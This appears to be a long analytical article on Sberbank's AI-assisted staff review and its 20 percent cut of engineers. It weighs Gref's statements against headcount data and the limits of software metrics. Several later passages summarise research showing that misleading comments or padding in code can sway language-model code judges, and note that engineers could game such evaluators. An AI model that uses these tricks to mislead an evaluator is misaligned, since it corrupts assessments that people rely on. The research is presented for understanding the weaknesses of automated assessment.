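# Sberbank's 20 percent cut in engineering staff after an AI performance review

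## What Gref said and how many people left

In 2025 Sberbank, the largest bank in Russia, used an AI system to assess part of its staff and its projects. In November its chief executive, German Gref, announced that by 1 January the bank would cut a fifth of the staff it had analysed. In February 2026 he told a different audience that Sberbank had cut 20 percent of its engineers during 2025 and had now paused the cuts. The public record consists only of Gref's remarks on those two occasions, press reports of them, and the staff totals in Sberbank's accounts.

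Sberbank dates from 1841, and the Russian state, through its Ministry of Finance, owns 50 percent of the shares plus one. According to Sberbank's *Summary Consolidated Financial Statements* for 2025, the bank had 10,638 banking offices at the end of that year, and the group (the bank and its subsidiaries) had 291,795 full-time employees. The subsidiaries include technology and e-commerce businesses. Group profit rose from 1.58 trillion roubles in 2024 to 1.71 trillion in 2025, so losses do not explain the staff cuts. Gref, whose first name English-language reports often spell Herman, is a former economy minister and has run Sberbank since 2007.

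### The statement of November 2025

The job cuts came up in a conversation about satellites at AI Journey, an international conference on artificial intelligence. Its tenth edition ran from 19 to 21 November 2025 at Sberbank's Moscow headquarters, as TASS reported in *Putin delivering speech at international AI conference in Moscow*, and President Vladimir Putin spoke on the first day. The Moscow Times (2025) described the exchange in *Sberbank Using AI to Cut 20% of Staff by End of 2025*. Putin asked whether Sberbank planned to invest in satellite development. Gref answered that the bank's spending on AI, about $1 billion a year, left little room for other investments. Putin then urged Sberbank to free up money by using AI to cut non-essential expenses.

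Gref replied that the bank was already doing this. In the newspaper's English version, Gref spoke of cutting "20% of the staff we analyzed and identified as inefficient" with the help of a multi-agent AI system during 2025, and promised to complete the reduction by 1 January. A multi-agent system is software in which several AI models, each with its own task, pass work to one another to reach a joint result. Gref added that Sberbank was shutting down inefficient projects as well as cutting the jobs of inefficient employees. (Putin disliked the phrase and answered that there are only employees whom Gref had managed poorly.)

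The quotation limits the 20 percent figure to "the staff we analyzed", but does not describe those staff or give the number of people or the date of the assessment. The Moscow Times omits this limit from its headline, which refers to 20 percent "of Staff", and from its opening, which reports Sberbank laying off 20 percent of its employees. The quotation with the narrower wording appears several paragraphs later.

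Gref also talked to journalists on the sidelines of the conference, where he put the bank's AI investment at 150 billion roubles for 2025, according to Interfax's *Sberbank to increase investments in AI to 350 bln rubles in 2026* (2025). The evidence on who was in the group under review is second-hand. According to a news aggregator's summary, Particle.news' *Sber to Cut Nearly 20% of Staff by Jan. 1*, Gref explained that the cuts fell mainly on the "central apparatus" (the headquarters staff, as distinct from the branch network) and on project teams developing products. In the same summary, the AI system proposed closing projects that it rated as ineffective, and the posts attached to those projects were to be cut too. Gref also told reporters that human experts had checked the system's assessments and found them over 80 percent accurate.

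An aggregator condenses what other outlets have published, so its text is poor evidence for Gref's exact words. Two other outlets also place the cut in the central office. The Russian news site www1.ru describes the November plan as a cut of a fifth of central-office employees, as does *Греф* (2026), which the Siberian news agency SIA.RU published ten months after the conference. All three reports may come from one agency dispatch, so they should not count as independent sources. The cut probably did fall on the central office, but the exact boundary of the group under review remains unknown.

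### The statement of February 2026

Gref returned to the subject on 11 February 2026, in a speech at the Public Administration Congress. The fullest quotation, in English translation, is on www1.ru. Gref said Sberbank had reduced "20% of our staff last year, 20% of engineers". He said this would have been unthinkable even three years earlier, because the number of engineers was growing exponentially. According to Gref, the bank had "reduced living people", which had been a shock inside the company. He said it had now paused, although in principle it needed to move on.

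Gref first says "staff", then immediately narrows this to "engineers". He seems to be correcting himself, since cutting a fifth of all staff would be very different from cutting a fifth of engineers, and the headcount below shows that Sberbank did not cut a fifth of all staff.

In the quotation printed by www1.ru, Gref does not attribute the loss of a fifth of the engineers to the AI review. He does not mention AI, the multi-agent system, the assessment, inefficient employees or closed projects. The site makes the connection in its own text, which opens with the claim that Sberbank used AI to carry out the 2025 reduction and returns to the November announcement after the quotation. A reader who skims the article will come away believing that Gref made the connection himself.

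Interfax's report on the same appearance, *All banking processes could be transferred to AI going forward* (2026), is entirely about AI but doesn't mention the engineers, the 20 percent or the pause. According to the report, Gref told the congress that AI was now used in 99.9 percent of decisions about individual customers and an average of 75 percent of those about companies, with two products excepted. He also said, "We are moving toward eliminating people from all processes." Neither outlet prints the full speech, so it remains unclear whether Gref himself tied the engineers to the review.

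If anything, the Interfax report makes the February remarks harder to interpret. In November, Gref had described AI as a system that marked projects and people as ineffective. In February, he spoke mainly about AI replacing people in the bank's processes. The quoted sentences are consistent with engineers losing their jobs in 2025 for either reason, or in an ordinary budget cut unrelated to AI.

Gref probably meant the same 20 percent both times. He made both statements in the same year and gave the same fraction, and a team that develops products for a bank will consist largely of software engineers. If he did mean the same 20 percent, "the staff we analyzed", the central office with its project teams, and "engineers" are three loose descriptions of roughly the same people. It is also possible that Sberbank ran an AI assessment at headquarters, separately cut engineering jobs across the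 group, and happened to arrive at 20 percent in both. That seems less likely to me than Gref being imprecise about which group the 20 percent was a share of, but his quoted words don't rule it out.

### The headcount

Sberbank publishes its number of employees in a note to its accounts. The figures for the ends of 2024 and 2025 come from its annual accounts, and those for March 2026 come from its first-quarter accounts. The figure for September 2025 comes from The Moscow Times.

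| Date | Full-time employees, whole group | Change since the previous date | Banking offices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2024 | 308,092 | | 11,524 |
| 30 September 2025 | 294,578 | −13,514 | |
| 31 December 2025 | 291,795 | −2,783 | 10,638 |
| 31 March 2026 | 289,721 | −2,074 | 10,440 |

The group's headcount fell by 4.4 percent in the first nine months of 2025 and by 16,297 people, or 5.3 percent, over the whole year. These figures are departures minus hires. The Russian text of the first-quarter accounts uses the term "full staff units", which suggests that headcount is measured in full-time equivalents, with two half-time employees counted as one.

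The group lost an average of about 4,500 people a quarter from January to September 2025, but only 2,783 in the last quarter, when Gref was promising to complete the reduction. It lost 2,074 in the first quarter of 2026, when he announced the pause. Either most of the cut was over by the time Gref described it to Putin, or it was small enough to be hidden by other staffing changes in a group of this size.

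### A fifth of what?

Sberbank did not reduce its total staff by 20 percent. A fifth of its 308,092 employees is about 61,600 people. By the end of September 13,514 had gone, so a cut of that size would have required about 48,000 more to leave by New Year. The net fall in those three months was 2,783, which left the group with about 45,000 more employees at the end of the year than a 20 percent cut would have. Even if 61,600 people did leave and Sberbank hired 45,300 others, that would be staff turnover rather than a 20 percent reduction.

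The November quotation can also be read very narrowly. "20% of the staff we analyzed and identified as inefficient" could mean a fifth of those found inefficient. If the system had marked 5,000 people as inefficient, 1,000 would go and 4,000 would stay. This reading is grammatically possible but odd, because Gref went on to say that Sberbank was cutting the jobs of inefficient employees, and on this reading the bank would have kept four out of five of them.

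More plausibly, Gref meant that the bank found a fifth of the people it reviewed inefficient and was cutting that fifth. The number of jobs cut would then depend on how many people the bank reviewed, which Gref does not say in his quoted remarks. If it reviewed 10,000 people, for example, it cut 2,000 jobs.

Sberbank's headcount note has only a total for the group, so the number of people in a fifth of the central office can't be calculated from it. In September 2026, Gref said that about 200,000 people work in his "network", according to SIA.RU. If he meant the branch network, about 90,000 employees work outside it, divided in unknown proportion between headquarters and the subsidiaries. If half of them, 45,000, were central-office staff after the cut, there were about 56,000 before it, and the cut removed about 11,000. If a quarter were, it removed between 5,000 and 6,000. These proportions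 are guesses, and they show only that a real 20 percent cut at headquarters could amount to a few percent of the group.

Engineers were the only group Gref named in February. The headcount note does not break down employees by occupation, so it does not show how many engineers Sberbank had before and after the cut, and the claim cannot be checked directly.

### Why the group total cannot settle the matter

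The fall of 16,297 is not even indirect evidence that something large happened to the engineers or that Gref exaggerated.

The group's published headcount fell by a net 16,297, but that total doesn't show how many engineers left. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the group had 30,000 engineers at the end of 2024. A 20 percent cut would remove 6,000 of them, or 1.9 percent of all employees, and other occupations would have lost a net 10,297 people. If Sberbank had cut no engineers, a net loss of 16,297 people in other occupations would produce the same total. The total doesn't set a firm upper limit on the engineering cut either. If the group had had 100,000 engineers and lost 20,000, a net gain of 3,703 people elsewhere would also produce the published figure.

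The branch network alone could plausibly account for most of the fall in headcount. Sberbank closed a net 886 banking offices in 2025, nearly 8 percent of the total. If 200,000 people work in the network, that is about 19 per office, so the closures would account for roughly 17,000 people, slightly more than the group's whole net loss for the year. The true contribution was probably smaller, because banks tend to close their smaller offices first and can move staff to others nearby. The 200,000 is also a round number from a year later and may include regional managers. Still, the estimate is enough to show that a fall of this size can be explained without a cut among engineers. SIA.RU also cites earlier reports that AI let Sberbank eliminate 65 percent of the posts of managers who oversaw branches in the regions, and any such losses would count toward the same total.

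Hiring offsets departures in the group's total headcount, even when the new employees do different jobs from those who left. CNews' *Сбербанк в 3 раза увеличил найм на направления, связанные с ИИ* (2026) reports that Sberbank hired 279 machine-learning specialists, 95 people in other AI roles and 616 in data labelling (preparing examples from which AI models learn) in the first nine months of 2026. The total of 990 was nearly three times the number for all of 2025, the year of the cut, which implies somewhat more than 330 AI-related hires that year.

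Gref's remark could mean that 20 percent of Sberbank's engineers left, or that the total number of engineers fell by 20 percent. These figures may differ because many of the machine-learning hires are presumably engineers. If Sberbank dismissed 20 percent of its engineers and hired new ones in the same year, the total would have fallen by less than 20 percent. Comparing the number of engineers at the start and end of the year would show only the change in the total.

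The group's headcount can also change without anyone losing a job. When Sberbank sells a subsidiary, for example, that company's employees are no longer counted. This was probably a minor factor in 2025, because Sberbank's list of principal subsidiaries stayed the same and its cash-flow statement shows only small sums for companies bought (2.3 billion roubles) and sold (0.2 billion roubles).

### Dismissed, resigned, moved or never hired

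Even an exact figure for the drop in engineers would not show what happened to them, because a company can reduce its staff by 20 percent in several ways that affect employees quite differently.

The most straightforward way to cut staff is redundancy, in which the employer abolishes a post and dismisses whoever holds it, regardless of how well that person works. Employees may also resign and not be replaced. The company may transfer people to another department or subsidiary, which shrinks the engineering department but not the group's headcount. Or it may delete vacancies from its staffing plan. A department with 100 posts and 80 people can report a 20 percent cut in posts without anyone leaving.

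Gref's phrase "living people" makes most sense as a contrast with empty posts. Together with the remark about shock inside the company, it is good evidence that the reduction went beyond cutting vacancies. It does not show how the people left, or whether all of them left the group. Some could plausibly have been transferred within it. According to SIA.RU, Gref said at the Moscow start-up summit in September 2026 that he spent much of his time thinking up new businesses to occupy the people banking no longer needed, but he was speaking generally and did not mention the engineers of 2025.

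It can also be hard to tell a dismissal from a voluntary departure, as a later case at the music-streaming service Zvuk, formerly SberZvuk, shows. CNews, in *В бывшем стриминговом сервисе Сбербанка проходят увольнения. Под ударом технологический блок* (2026), spoke to two current employees and one former one about job cuts at Zvuk that began in September 2026 and fell mainly on technical staff. One of them recalled that managers at a meeting had given a figure of 150 to 250 people. Staff heard that the cuts came because Zvuk had missed its annual targets from Sberbank, reaching about 75 percent of them on the key measures. Zvuk confirmed only that it was revising the structure of some teams, and gave no number.

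According to the employees, the company offered people a choice between leaving almost at once with one or two months' salary and working about another month with a payment of about two months' salary. Either way, they would sign an agreement to end their contract by mutual consent. One source told CNews that the head of personnel had said outright that Zvuk would not use the redundancy procedure. If this is right, Zvuk would record no redundancies, however many of the 150 to 250 people left.

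## How an AI system can assess engineers' work

Very little is public about the AI system Sberbank used in its review. Reports of Gref's November remarks differ on what the system identified. According to www1.ru, it selected employees whose work was "recognized as useless", while according to Particle.news's summary, it flagged roles and projects. Gref, as quoted in The Moscow Times, didn't distinguish what the software did from what managers did.

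If the AI system assessed each person's work, a good engineer on a failing project could keep the job, but if it assessed projects, everyone on a failing project was at risk, however well they worked. The bank may have assessed both.

Sberbank does not appear to have published a technical account of the system. Outsiders do not know what data and criteria it used, how it weighted the criteria, which AI model it ran on, how many months of work it covered, or whether it rated engineers and other headquarters staff on the same scale. Gref's term "multi-agent" does not show what the models analyzed, and it also describes much of what the bank builds. Interfax reported that in December 2025 Gref told investors Sberbank had hundreds of AI assistants in its key processes and more than a thousand in development, along with systems that combine several assistants.

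### Tools the bank has described

Sberbank has been more open about Pretium, a tool from its property department, which manages more than 17,000 properties and budgets in the tens of billions of roubles. Evgeny Babenkov's presentation on Pretium, which gives results for 2025, describes a multi-agent system that follows tasks from start to finish and analyses "digital traces", the time-stamped records that employees leave in the software they use. Pretium is an example of what the bank can build, but the presentation does not mention the staff cut, and there is no public evidence that Pretium played any part in it.

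In Pretium, a specialist lays out a process as a series of tasks with time limits. The software creates the tasks, assigns them to employees and checks for deviations, such as missed deadlines. If an employee keeps missing deadlines or choosing the wrong templates, an AI assistant offers instructions, selects training material and sets a test. The employee's manager receives a report on the training and, if the deviations continue, an automatic alert called an escalation. The manager then decides what to do. In its first year, Pretium had more than 1,500 users and handled more than 800,000 tasks. It produced more than 1,000 escalations, or roughly one for every 800 tasks.

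Pretium compares what people do with a prescribed process. This is feasible in property management because someone can write down the right steps and the deadline in advance. The comparison does not measure how hard a task was or whether it was worth doing. Engineering work rarely follows a fixed sequence, so software that assesses engineers needs some other standard.

Another of the bank's tools looks for inefficiency without a prescribed process. TASS's *Sber plans to market new AI agent for process analytics in 2026* (2025) describes an agent that takes a dataset and a question from a user, calculates the key metrics, tests dozens of hypotheses at once and writes a report on the likely causes of inefficiency, with recommendations. Sberbank was still testing it on 20 November 2025, the day after Gref told Putin about the staff review, so the agent is unlikely to have been the main tool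 in that review.

The closest published example to a staff review is a multi-agent system for data analysis, presented in autumn 2025 slides from Sber AI Lab, the bank's research centre. In the sample request, a user supplies several years of employees' productivity metrics and their promotion history, and asks for a model that will determine whether to promote someone. Separate agents rephrase the request, write code, check the result and suggest improvements, then return a trained model. This is a demonstration, and it doesn't show that the bank promotes anyone this way. Any model trained on past promotions learns to predict whom managers promoted. If they overlooked good engineers who kept quiet, the model will reproduce the mistake and still score well when tested on the old data.

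### From work records to a ranking

To assess engineers, software has to combine scattered records into a judgment of a person or project. The steps described here are a general reconstruction of how this can work. It is unknown whether Sberbank's system followed them.

Anna, Boris and Vera are three imaginary engineers. Anna writes many small features for a mobile app. Boris keeps an old payment system running. Vera writes little code and spends most of her time reviewing colleagues' changes and teaching new staff.

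The software starts by collecting traces of their work. For engineers these are mainly commits (saved sets of changes to the code), tickets (entries in a task tracker, each describing a fault or a piece of work), comments on colleagues' code, and documents. For projects there are also budgets. Work that leaves no record drops out at this point, and no later step can bring it back. Vera's teaching leaves a few calendar entries at most. If Boris prevents a breakdown, nobody opens a ticket for it. The choice of period matters too. An engineer who spent two of the last three months on sick leave will look idle unless the software also has the leave records. (The law may also limit what an employer can collect.)

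Next the software has to credit each trace to a person and a project. If Vera spots a serious error in Anna's code and Anna corrects it, the corrected lines count as Anna's. AI coding tools make authorship even harder to determine. According to CNews, by June 2026 Sberbank's programmers were using AI agents more often than ordinary chat with an AI assistant. These agents carry out programming tasks largely by themselves, so an engineer using one can commit thousands of lines after an hour's work.

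Reviewing is especially hard to credit accurately. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) tested whether the features of a code change at submission can predict how much review it will need. Its model explained only 20 percent of the variation in the number of review comments. It explained 12 percent of the variation in how long a change took to be accepted into the main code, because that time also depends on how busy the reviewers are and how the team works. A formula that credited Vera by the size of the changes she reviewed would therefore be a poor guide to how much work she had done.

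Assessing projects by their own budgets has a similar problem. The cost of Boris's payment system appears in his project's budget, but the benefit appears in every other project that takes payments, so his project seems only to lose money.

Models then turn the traces into scores. A simple count needs no AI. A language model, which is trained on huge amounts of text and can read code, can also rate qualities that no count captures, such as how difficult a problem was. Suppose the records for three months look like this, with one code change per ticket:

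| Engineer | Lines changed | Tickets closed | Average difficulty of a change (1 to 5, rated by a language model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 9,000 | 40 | 2 |
| Boris | 600 | 60 | 3 |
| Vera | 1,500 | 5 | 4 |

Each engineer comes first on one measure and last on another. The order is Anna, Vera, Boris by lines changed; Boris, Anna, Vera by tickets closed; and Vera, Boris, Anna by average difficulty. If the software instead uses total difficulty, which is the average multiplied by the number of changes, Boris gets 180 points, Anna 80 and Vera 20, so Vera drops from first place to last. None of these measures counts Vera's reviews of colleagues' changes.

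To get a single score for each engineer, someone has to choose weights. Suppose the software scales each column so that the top engineer gets 100 points and the others get proportionately fewer. With equal weights, Anna scores 72, Boris 61 and Vera 42. If difficulty gets 70 percent of the weight and lines and tickets get 15 percent each, the order reverses, with Vera at 74, Boris at 69 and Anna at 60. Averaging their positions in the three rankings produces a three-way tie. Equal weights are also a choice, because they make lines and tickets together count twice as much as difficulty.

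In a multi-agent system, one model could score the code, another the tickets and a third the documents, while a fourth combines the results. This division allows one model to check another's work, but it can also hide mistakes, because a model that receives only the totals cannot detect that an earlier one credited a correction to the wrong engineer.

Finally, the software ranks the engineers and applies a cut-off. The ranking puts different jobs on one scale, so it compares engineers who review code with those who write features. Among 1,000 engineers, a 20 percent cut-off falls between the 200th and 201st from the bottom, though there may be no practical difference between them. It also selects 200 people even if all 1,000 do good work. It is unclear from Gref's quoted remarks whether Sberbank set the 20 percent in advance or counted the engineers who fell below a fixed standard.

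### How well software can judge code

Counting lines of code is a bad way to measure effort. *The standard coder* (2019) compared the average size of a commit with the average time spent coding it across 108 open-source Java projects. The correlation was only 0.25 for new lines and 0.21 for lines added plus lines deleted, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. A machine-learning model trained to estimate how long a change should normally take achieved a correlation of 0.80.

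Yegor Denisov-Blanch and colleagues at Stanford University compared a model with human experts in *Predicting Expert Evaluations in Software Code Reviews* (2024). Ten Java experts, each with more than ten years' experience, answered seven questions about each of 70 commits by 18 authors. The model was a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, rather than a language model. Its inputs included the structure and complexity of the code and the number of lines changed.

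| What the experts rated | Consistency among experts (1 is perfect) | Correlation of the model with the average expert |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to write the code | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Hours including debugging and testing | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Difficulty of the problem | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Experience of the author | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| Maintainability | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| Structure (two questions) | 0.50 and 0.51 | 0.70 and 0.72 |

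The model predicted the experts' time estimates well and their difficulty ratings fairly well. It did badly on maintainability (how easily others can change the code later), and the experts agreed much less about that. The researchers warn that the experts disagreed too much about structure for their average rating to be reliable.

According to the paper, the researchers trained the model on nine experts' ratings and tested it on the tenth's, repeating this for each expert. This made the test easier than it sounds, because the model had already learned from ratings of the same 70 commits. The results show how well it predicts another expert's opinion of familiar code, and it may do worse on new code. The study also rated commits rather than people. An estimate that a change takes eight hours does not show whether the change was worth making, and 18 authors are too few to establish that adding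 up commits ranks engineers correctly.

Other tools have done much better on maintainability. *Ghost Echoes Revealed* (2024) tested several against human assessments of Java code. It compared them by AUC, the probability that a tool rates a randomly chosen hard-to-maintain file as worse than a randomly chosen easy one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The best machine-learning model scored 0.97 and the average human expert 0.83. Two measures from the same commercial product, SonarQube, scored 0.86 and 0.60. An employer who used the weaker SonarQube measure would get many false alarms from a respectable tool, so it matters that Sberbank has not named the measures it used.

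Language models do well when the question is narrow. *CommitSuite* (2026) had three experienced developers and the model DeepSeek-V3 answer yes-or-no questions about the messages describing 300 commits, or saved code changes, and the model was slightly more reliable than the humans. In *Evaluating Generated Commit Messages with Large Language Models* (2025), people needed about six days to rate 800 such messages. A model rated them within an hour, at a cost of about eight cents a message, and agreed with the human raters almost as well as they agreed with one another. But the models sometimes gave identical messages different scores, so the result for an engineer close to the cut-off could change from one run to the next.

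Judging the code itself is harder. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) compared the judgments of 13 AI models with those of developers who had chosen between two pieces of AI-written code in autocompletion, chat and editing. The best models agreed with the developers only 6 to 18 percentage points more often than chance. Those figures exclude pairs on which a model changed its answer when the researchers swapped the order of the two pieces. On autocompletion, for example, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with developers on 68 percent of the pairs where its answer stayed the same, but on only 56 percent of all pairs.

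People do not fully agree about good code either. On a small set of 30 examples, the majority view of human annotators matched the original developer's choice 67 to 83 percent of the time, depending on the task. But some of the models' errors were systematic, such as preferring longer explanations of code in chat when developers preferred shorter ones. Choosing between two snippets is also very different from judging someone's year of work. The 13 models tested included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which were among the leading models in 2025, when Sberbank carried out its review, though newer models may judge better.

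Language models can misjudge even whether code works, which should be easier to assess than whether it is good. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested six language models on 2,000 solutions to programming-contest problems, half of them correct, then altered the code in ways that did not affect how it ran. Adding comments that misdescribed the purpose of correct Java code reduced the share that GPT-4o recognised as correct from 86.5 to 59.8 percent. A comment suggesting that the author was a beginner reduced it to 80.1 percent. Old software often contains outdated comments, so a model of this kind could easily mark Boris's working code as faulty.

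These results complicate one of the main arguments for using AI in such decisions, which is that it is independent. Software has no personal loyalties or grudges, but a model that changes its assessment because of a comment is still open to influence. In November 2026 the Russian news agency Prime reported Gref's view that AI makes decisions far more rationally and quickly because it is independent, though he was speaking generally, not about staff reviews.

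### The "ghost engineers"

In late 2024 Denisov-Blanch made a much bolder claim on social media. According to 404 Media's *Are Overemployed ‘Ghost Engineers’ Making Six Figures to Do Nothing?*, he wrote that his group had data on more than 50,000 engineers at hundreds of companies, and that about 9.5 percent of software engineers "do virtually nothing". He defined these ghost engineers as those whose measured performance is less than a tenth of the median engineer's, and said companies could save billions by laying them off.

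At the time, the group had published only a few graphs to support the figure. *Engagement* (2024), a post on the software blog Third Bit, called the study junk and accused Denisov-Blanch of dodging questions about method and refusing to share data. The September 2024 paper does not support the figure, because it tested ratings of 70 commits and did not test whether an engineer with a low total was doing nothing.

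According to figures from Denisov-Blanch that the security company Socket relayed on its blog, about 58 percent of the ghost engineers made fewer than three commits a month, and the rest made only trivial changes, such as editing one character. Vera, with five changes in three months, also makes fewer than three a month. One would expect a low count from someone who secretly works a second job, but also from someone who reviews, designs or manages.

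Denisov-Blanch told 404 Media that the analysis allowed for this, since companies had named employees to exclude because of their wider duties. When his team pointed out someone who seemed to do little, the company looked into it. It sometimes replied that the person was fine and was sometimes very surprised. So the method probably finds some people who do almost no work, but it also flags some who are doing their jobs. Without a count of each, the 9.5 percent is best read as the share of engineers whose work leaves few traces in code.

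Surveys of overwork and burnout are a weaker objection to the claim, because some engineers can be overworked while others are idle, and idle colleagues would add to the load on the rest. ITPro's *Are ‘ghost engineers’ stunting productivity in software development?* contrasts the claim with such surveys, including one in which 23 percent of developers worked overtime on at least ten days a month.

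Developer productivity researchers had warned against relying on one type of evidence well before this dispute. The SPACE framework, published in 2021, covers satisfaction, performance, activity, communication and efficiency, and recommends measuring several of these together. *SpaceX* (2025), a study that applies the framework and is unrelated to the rocket company, also argues that a single metric misleads because engineers' contributions vary with their experience, project and tasks. Vera would probably do better under SPACE because it includes collaboration. However, SPACE does not specify how much collaboration is worth compared with code, so an employer who wants a single ranking still has to decide that.

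### What people do once jobs depend on the score

A measure that works reasonably well while nobody pays attention to it can stop working once people's jobs depend on it, which economists and social scientists call Goodhart's law. This happens partly because people cheat. Denisov-Blanch told 404 Media that engineers add empty lines, make meaningless commits, or repeatedly submit a change and then reverse it. He also expected people to game keystroke monitoring. ITPro cites research by the software company Asana on "productivity theater", in which employees perform tasks mainly to look busy.

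Honest engineers also adapt to what the system measures, and this can do more damage than falsifying records. If the system counts tickets, Anna can split one piece of work into five, and Boris gains more from repairing the same fault every week than from removing its cause. Vera can improve her score by turning away colleagues who need help and writing code that nobody needs. Their scores rise while the bank gets less useful work from them.

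Empty lines distort a simple line count more easily than a language model's assessment, but other additions to the code can mislead the model. In experiments by Moon and colleagues, adding the comment "correct code" to faulty Python programs cut the share that Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised as faulty from 80.7 to 65.3 percent. Adding an unused function cut Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy on faulty Python code from 63.5 to 56.8 percent. The models remained vulnerable even when they had to write test cases before scoring. Engineers are well placed to discover such tricks, and an AI coding agent can produce large amounts of impressive-looking padding.

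An employer can prevent much of this gaming by running the review once, without warning, on existing records. If Sberbank did that in 2025, gaming probably distorted the results very little. The advantage doesn't last, because once a fifth of those reviewed have lost their jobs, the others have a strong incentive to guess what the system rewards. Keeping the criteria secret makes guessing harder, but it also prevents engineers from pointing out when the system has missed most of their work.

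Another option is to measure teams instead of individuals. Marco Argenti, the chief information officer of the American bank Goldman Sachs, argues for this when it comes to AI use. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Goldman Sachs’ tech boss says tracking individual AI usage isn’t useful* that the bank can see exactly how much each employee uses AI, including Argenti's 12,000 engineers. He doesn't find that detail helpful. "It would be like looking at only one player on the field," he said in May 2026. He explained that a player may move more without the team scoring more goals, because players also need to pass the ball. He prefers to measure how fast a team develops a feature, and looks for a backlog that shrinks quickly.

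Some other companies do assess individuals. Google has started to evaluate some software engineers on their use of AI tools, although managers can choose whether to consider that use, and Accenture requires fluency with AI for promotion. AI use is even easier to inflate than lines of code, since an engineer can set an agent to work on something pointless.

Argenti was talking about AI use, but his argument also applies to counts of lines of code and tickets. Vera's reviews help her teammates, so their effect appears in how fast the whole team works. Team measures have weaknesses too. A backlog also shrinks when a team stops writing down requests, and a team's speed does not show which member contributes least. If Sberbank's system mainly assessed projects, it was closer to Argenti's approach than to a ranking of individuals. But a project can fail because its budget was too small or because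 customers did not want the product, and closing it and cutting the attached posts would then remove good engineers along with weak ones.

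## What makes an employee "inefficient"

Gref told Putin that Sberbank was "shutting down inefficient projects and cutting jobs for inefficient employees". A project is inefficient if it costs more than it brings in, which an accountant can at least try to check. But an employer may call an employee inefficient for several unrelated reasons, and in some of those cases the employee has done nothing wrong.

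Putin objected at once. "There are no inefficient employees, only employees you have managed poorly," he said, in The Moscow Times's translation. The newspaper's account of the exchange ends there. According to Particle.news, Gref then accepted partial responsibility. That is plausible, since few heads of state-owned banks would contradict Putin in public, but the summary doesn't quote Gref and no other report confirms it. It's also unclear what he would have accepted responsibility for.

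### Four meanings of the word

An employee may be inefficient because they get little done, which is what most people mean by the term. Gleb, a fourth imaginary engineer alongside Anna, Boris and Vera, works on a profitable payment app and does about half as much work as his teammates, who have the same manager, tools and pay.

Other employees work well on something that earns nothing. If Anna writes excellent code for a mobile app that customers don't want, the bank still loses the money it spends on her.

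A good engineer may also hold a job that duplicates another. Suppose two teams each employ an engineer to maintain a login system, and one system could serve both teams. The bank would lose nothing if either engineer left, so reviewing them one at a time will make both look unnecessary. But only one of the jobs is redundant, because if both engineers left, nobody would maintain either system.

Finally, a manager may waste a capable employee's skills. Vera might be the best designer of large systems in her department but have a manager who gives her minor repairs and takes weeks to approve them. Another manager would get far more from her in the same job.

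All four situations can produce the same low review score, but they call for different remedies. Gleb needs a warning or training, and should be dismissed if neither works. Anna needs another project, the two login engineers need one system between them, and Vera needs a better manager.

An employer can cut jobs for efficiency without judging individual employees. A week after Gref's announcement, The Moscow Times (2025) reported job cuts at VTB, another large Russian bank, which planned to overhaul its loss-making retail division. VTB's Dmitry Pyanov described the cuts as "optimization aimed at increasing efficiency". They would affect a few percent of the bank's roughly 112,000 staff and, in retail, fall mainly on headquarters roles. Because Pyanov was talking about the efficiency of a division, someone who lost a job there could tell the next employer that the bank had shrunk its head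 office, while someone who left Sberbank after Gref's remarks risked being seen as one of the people an AI system had rated inefficient.

That difference can cost people money. *Layoffs and Lemons* (1991), by the economists Robert Gibbons and Lawrence Katz, compared American workers who lost their jobs when a plant closed with workers chosen for layoff. The results were consistent with the idea that prospective employers think less of the chosen workers, because a closure takes good and bad workers alike. Engineers on a closed project resemble the workers from the closed plant, unless their employer publicly calls them inefficient.

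### The argument for dismissal

Gref did not spell out why a poor result in the review should cost someone a job. A reasonable reconstruction has four premises:

1. The review is right that the person's work has low value.
2. The low value is due to the person, rather than to the project, team or manager.
3. The person could not do more valuable work elsewhere in the bank at a reasonable cost.
4. The money saved would do more good in another use.

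The review by itself is mainly evidence about the value of an employee's work. The bank needs other evidence to conclude that the person should go.

### Whether the work has low value

The argument for trusting the review is that software can read far more records than any manager and is independent, a quality Gref attributes to AI in general. He also told a technology conference in September 2026 that large models had already surpassed the best experts in finance, according to the regional news site V Gorode N, which cited the news agency RIA Novosti.

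The same speech contains the best evidence against trusting the review. Gref said that a year earlier nobody could seriously discuss giving AI agents complex tasks, because the accuracy of agent systems had reached 55 percent at best. That was September 2025, two months before he told Putin about the review. He was speaking about agents in general, and the figure may measure something quite different from the "over 80 percent" he gave for the review. But his remark is still relevant, because judging what an engineer's work was worth to a bank over a year is surely a complex task.

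Even a perfect reading of the records would not be enough to judge Boris, because the value of his maintenance shows only when something breaks. Suppose that without him the old payment system would have a 10 percent chance each year of a breakdown costing 200 million roubles, and that he reduces the chance to 2 percent. He then saves the bank an average of 16 million roubles a year (8 percent of 200 million). If employing him costs 6 million a year, the bank is 10 million better off on average.

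However, in nine years out of ten nothing would have broken without him either, so one year's records will rarely show what he contributed. If the bank dismissed him, there would be a 59 percent chance of five years without a breakdown, and the dismissal would look like a sound saving throughout. An idle engineer can also claim to be preventing disasters. To tell the two apart, the bank would have to compare breakdowns across many similar systems or ask someone who knows what Boris repairs.

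New products are similarly hard to value. They earn nothing before launch, so any estimate of their value depends on a forecast. This matters because the cuts reportedly fell partly on teams developing products.

### Whether the person is the cause

Output varies widely among people in the same job. John Hunter, Frank Schmidt and Michael Judiesch combined earlier data on employees' output in *Individual Differences in Output Variability as a Function of Job Complexity* (1990). Excluding sales jobs, they found that the standard deviation, a measure of spread around the average, was about 19 percent of average output in simple jobs, 32 percent in moderately complex ones and 48 percent in the most complex. In the most complex jobs, someone one standard deviation above the average therefore produces nearly three times as much as someone one standard deviation below it (148 percent of average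 output against 52 percent).

Those figures make Gleb believable and count against a literal reading of Putin's reply, because some people do little under any manager. Applied consistently, the reply also puts all the blame on the top of the bank, which Putin may have intended. Managers are employees too, so if Vera's manager wastes her talent, someone must have managed that manager poorly, and so on up to Gref.

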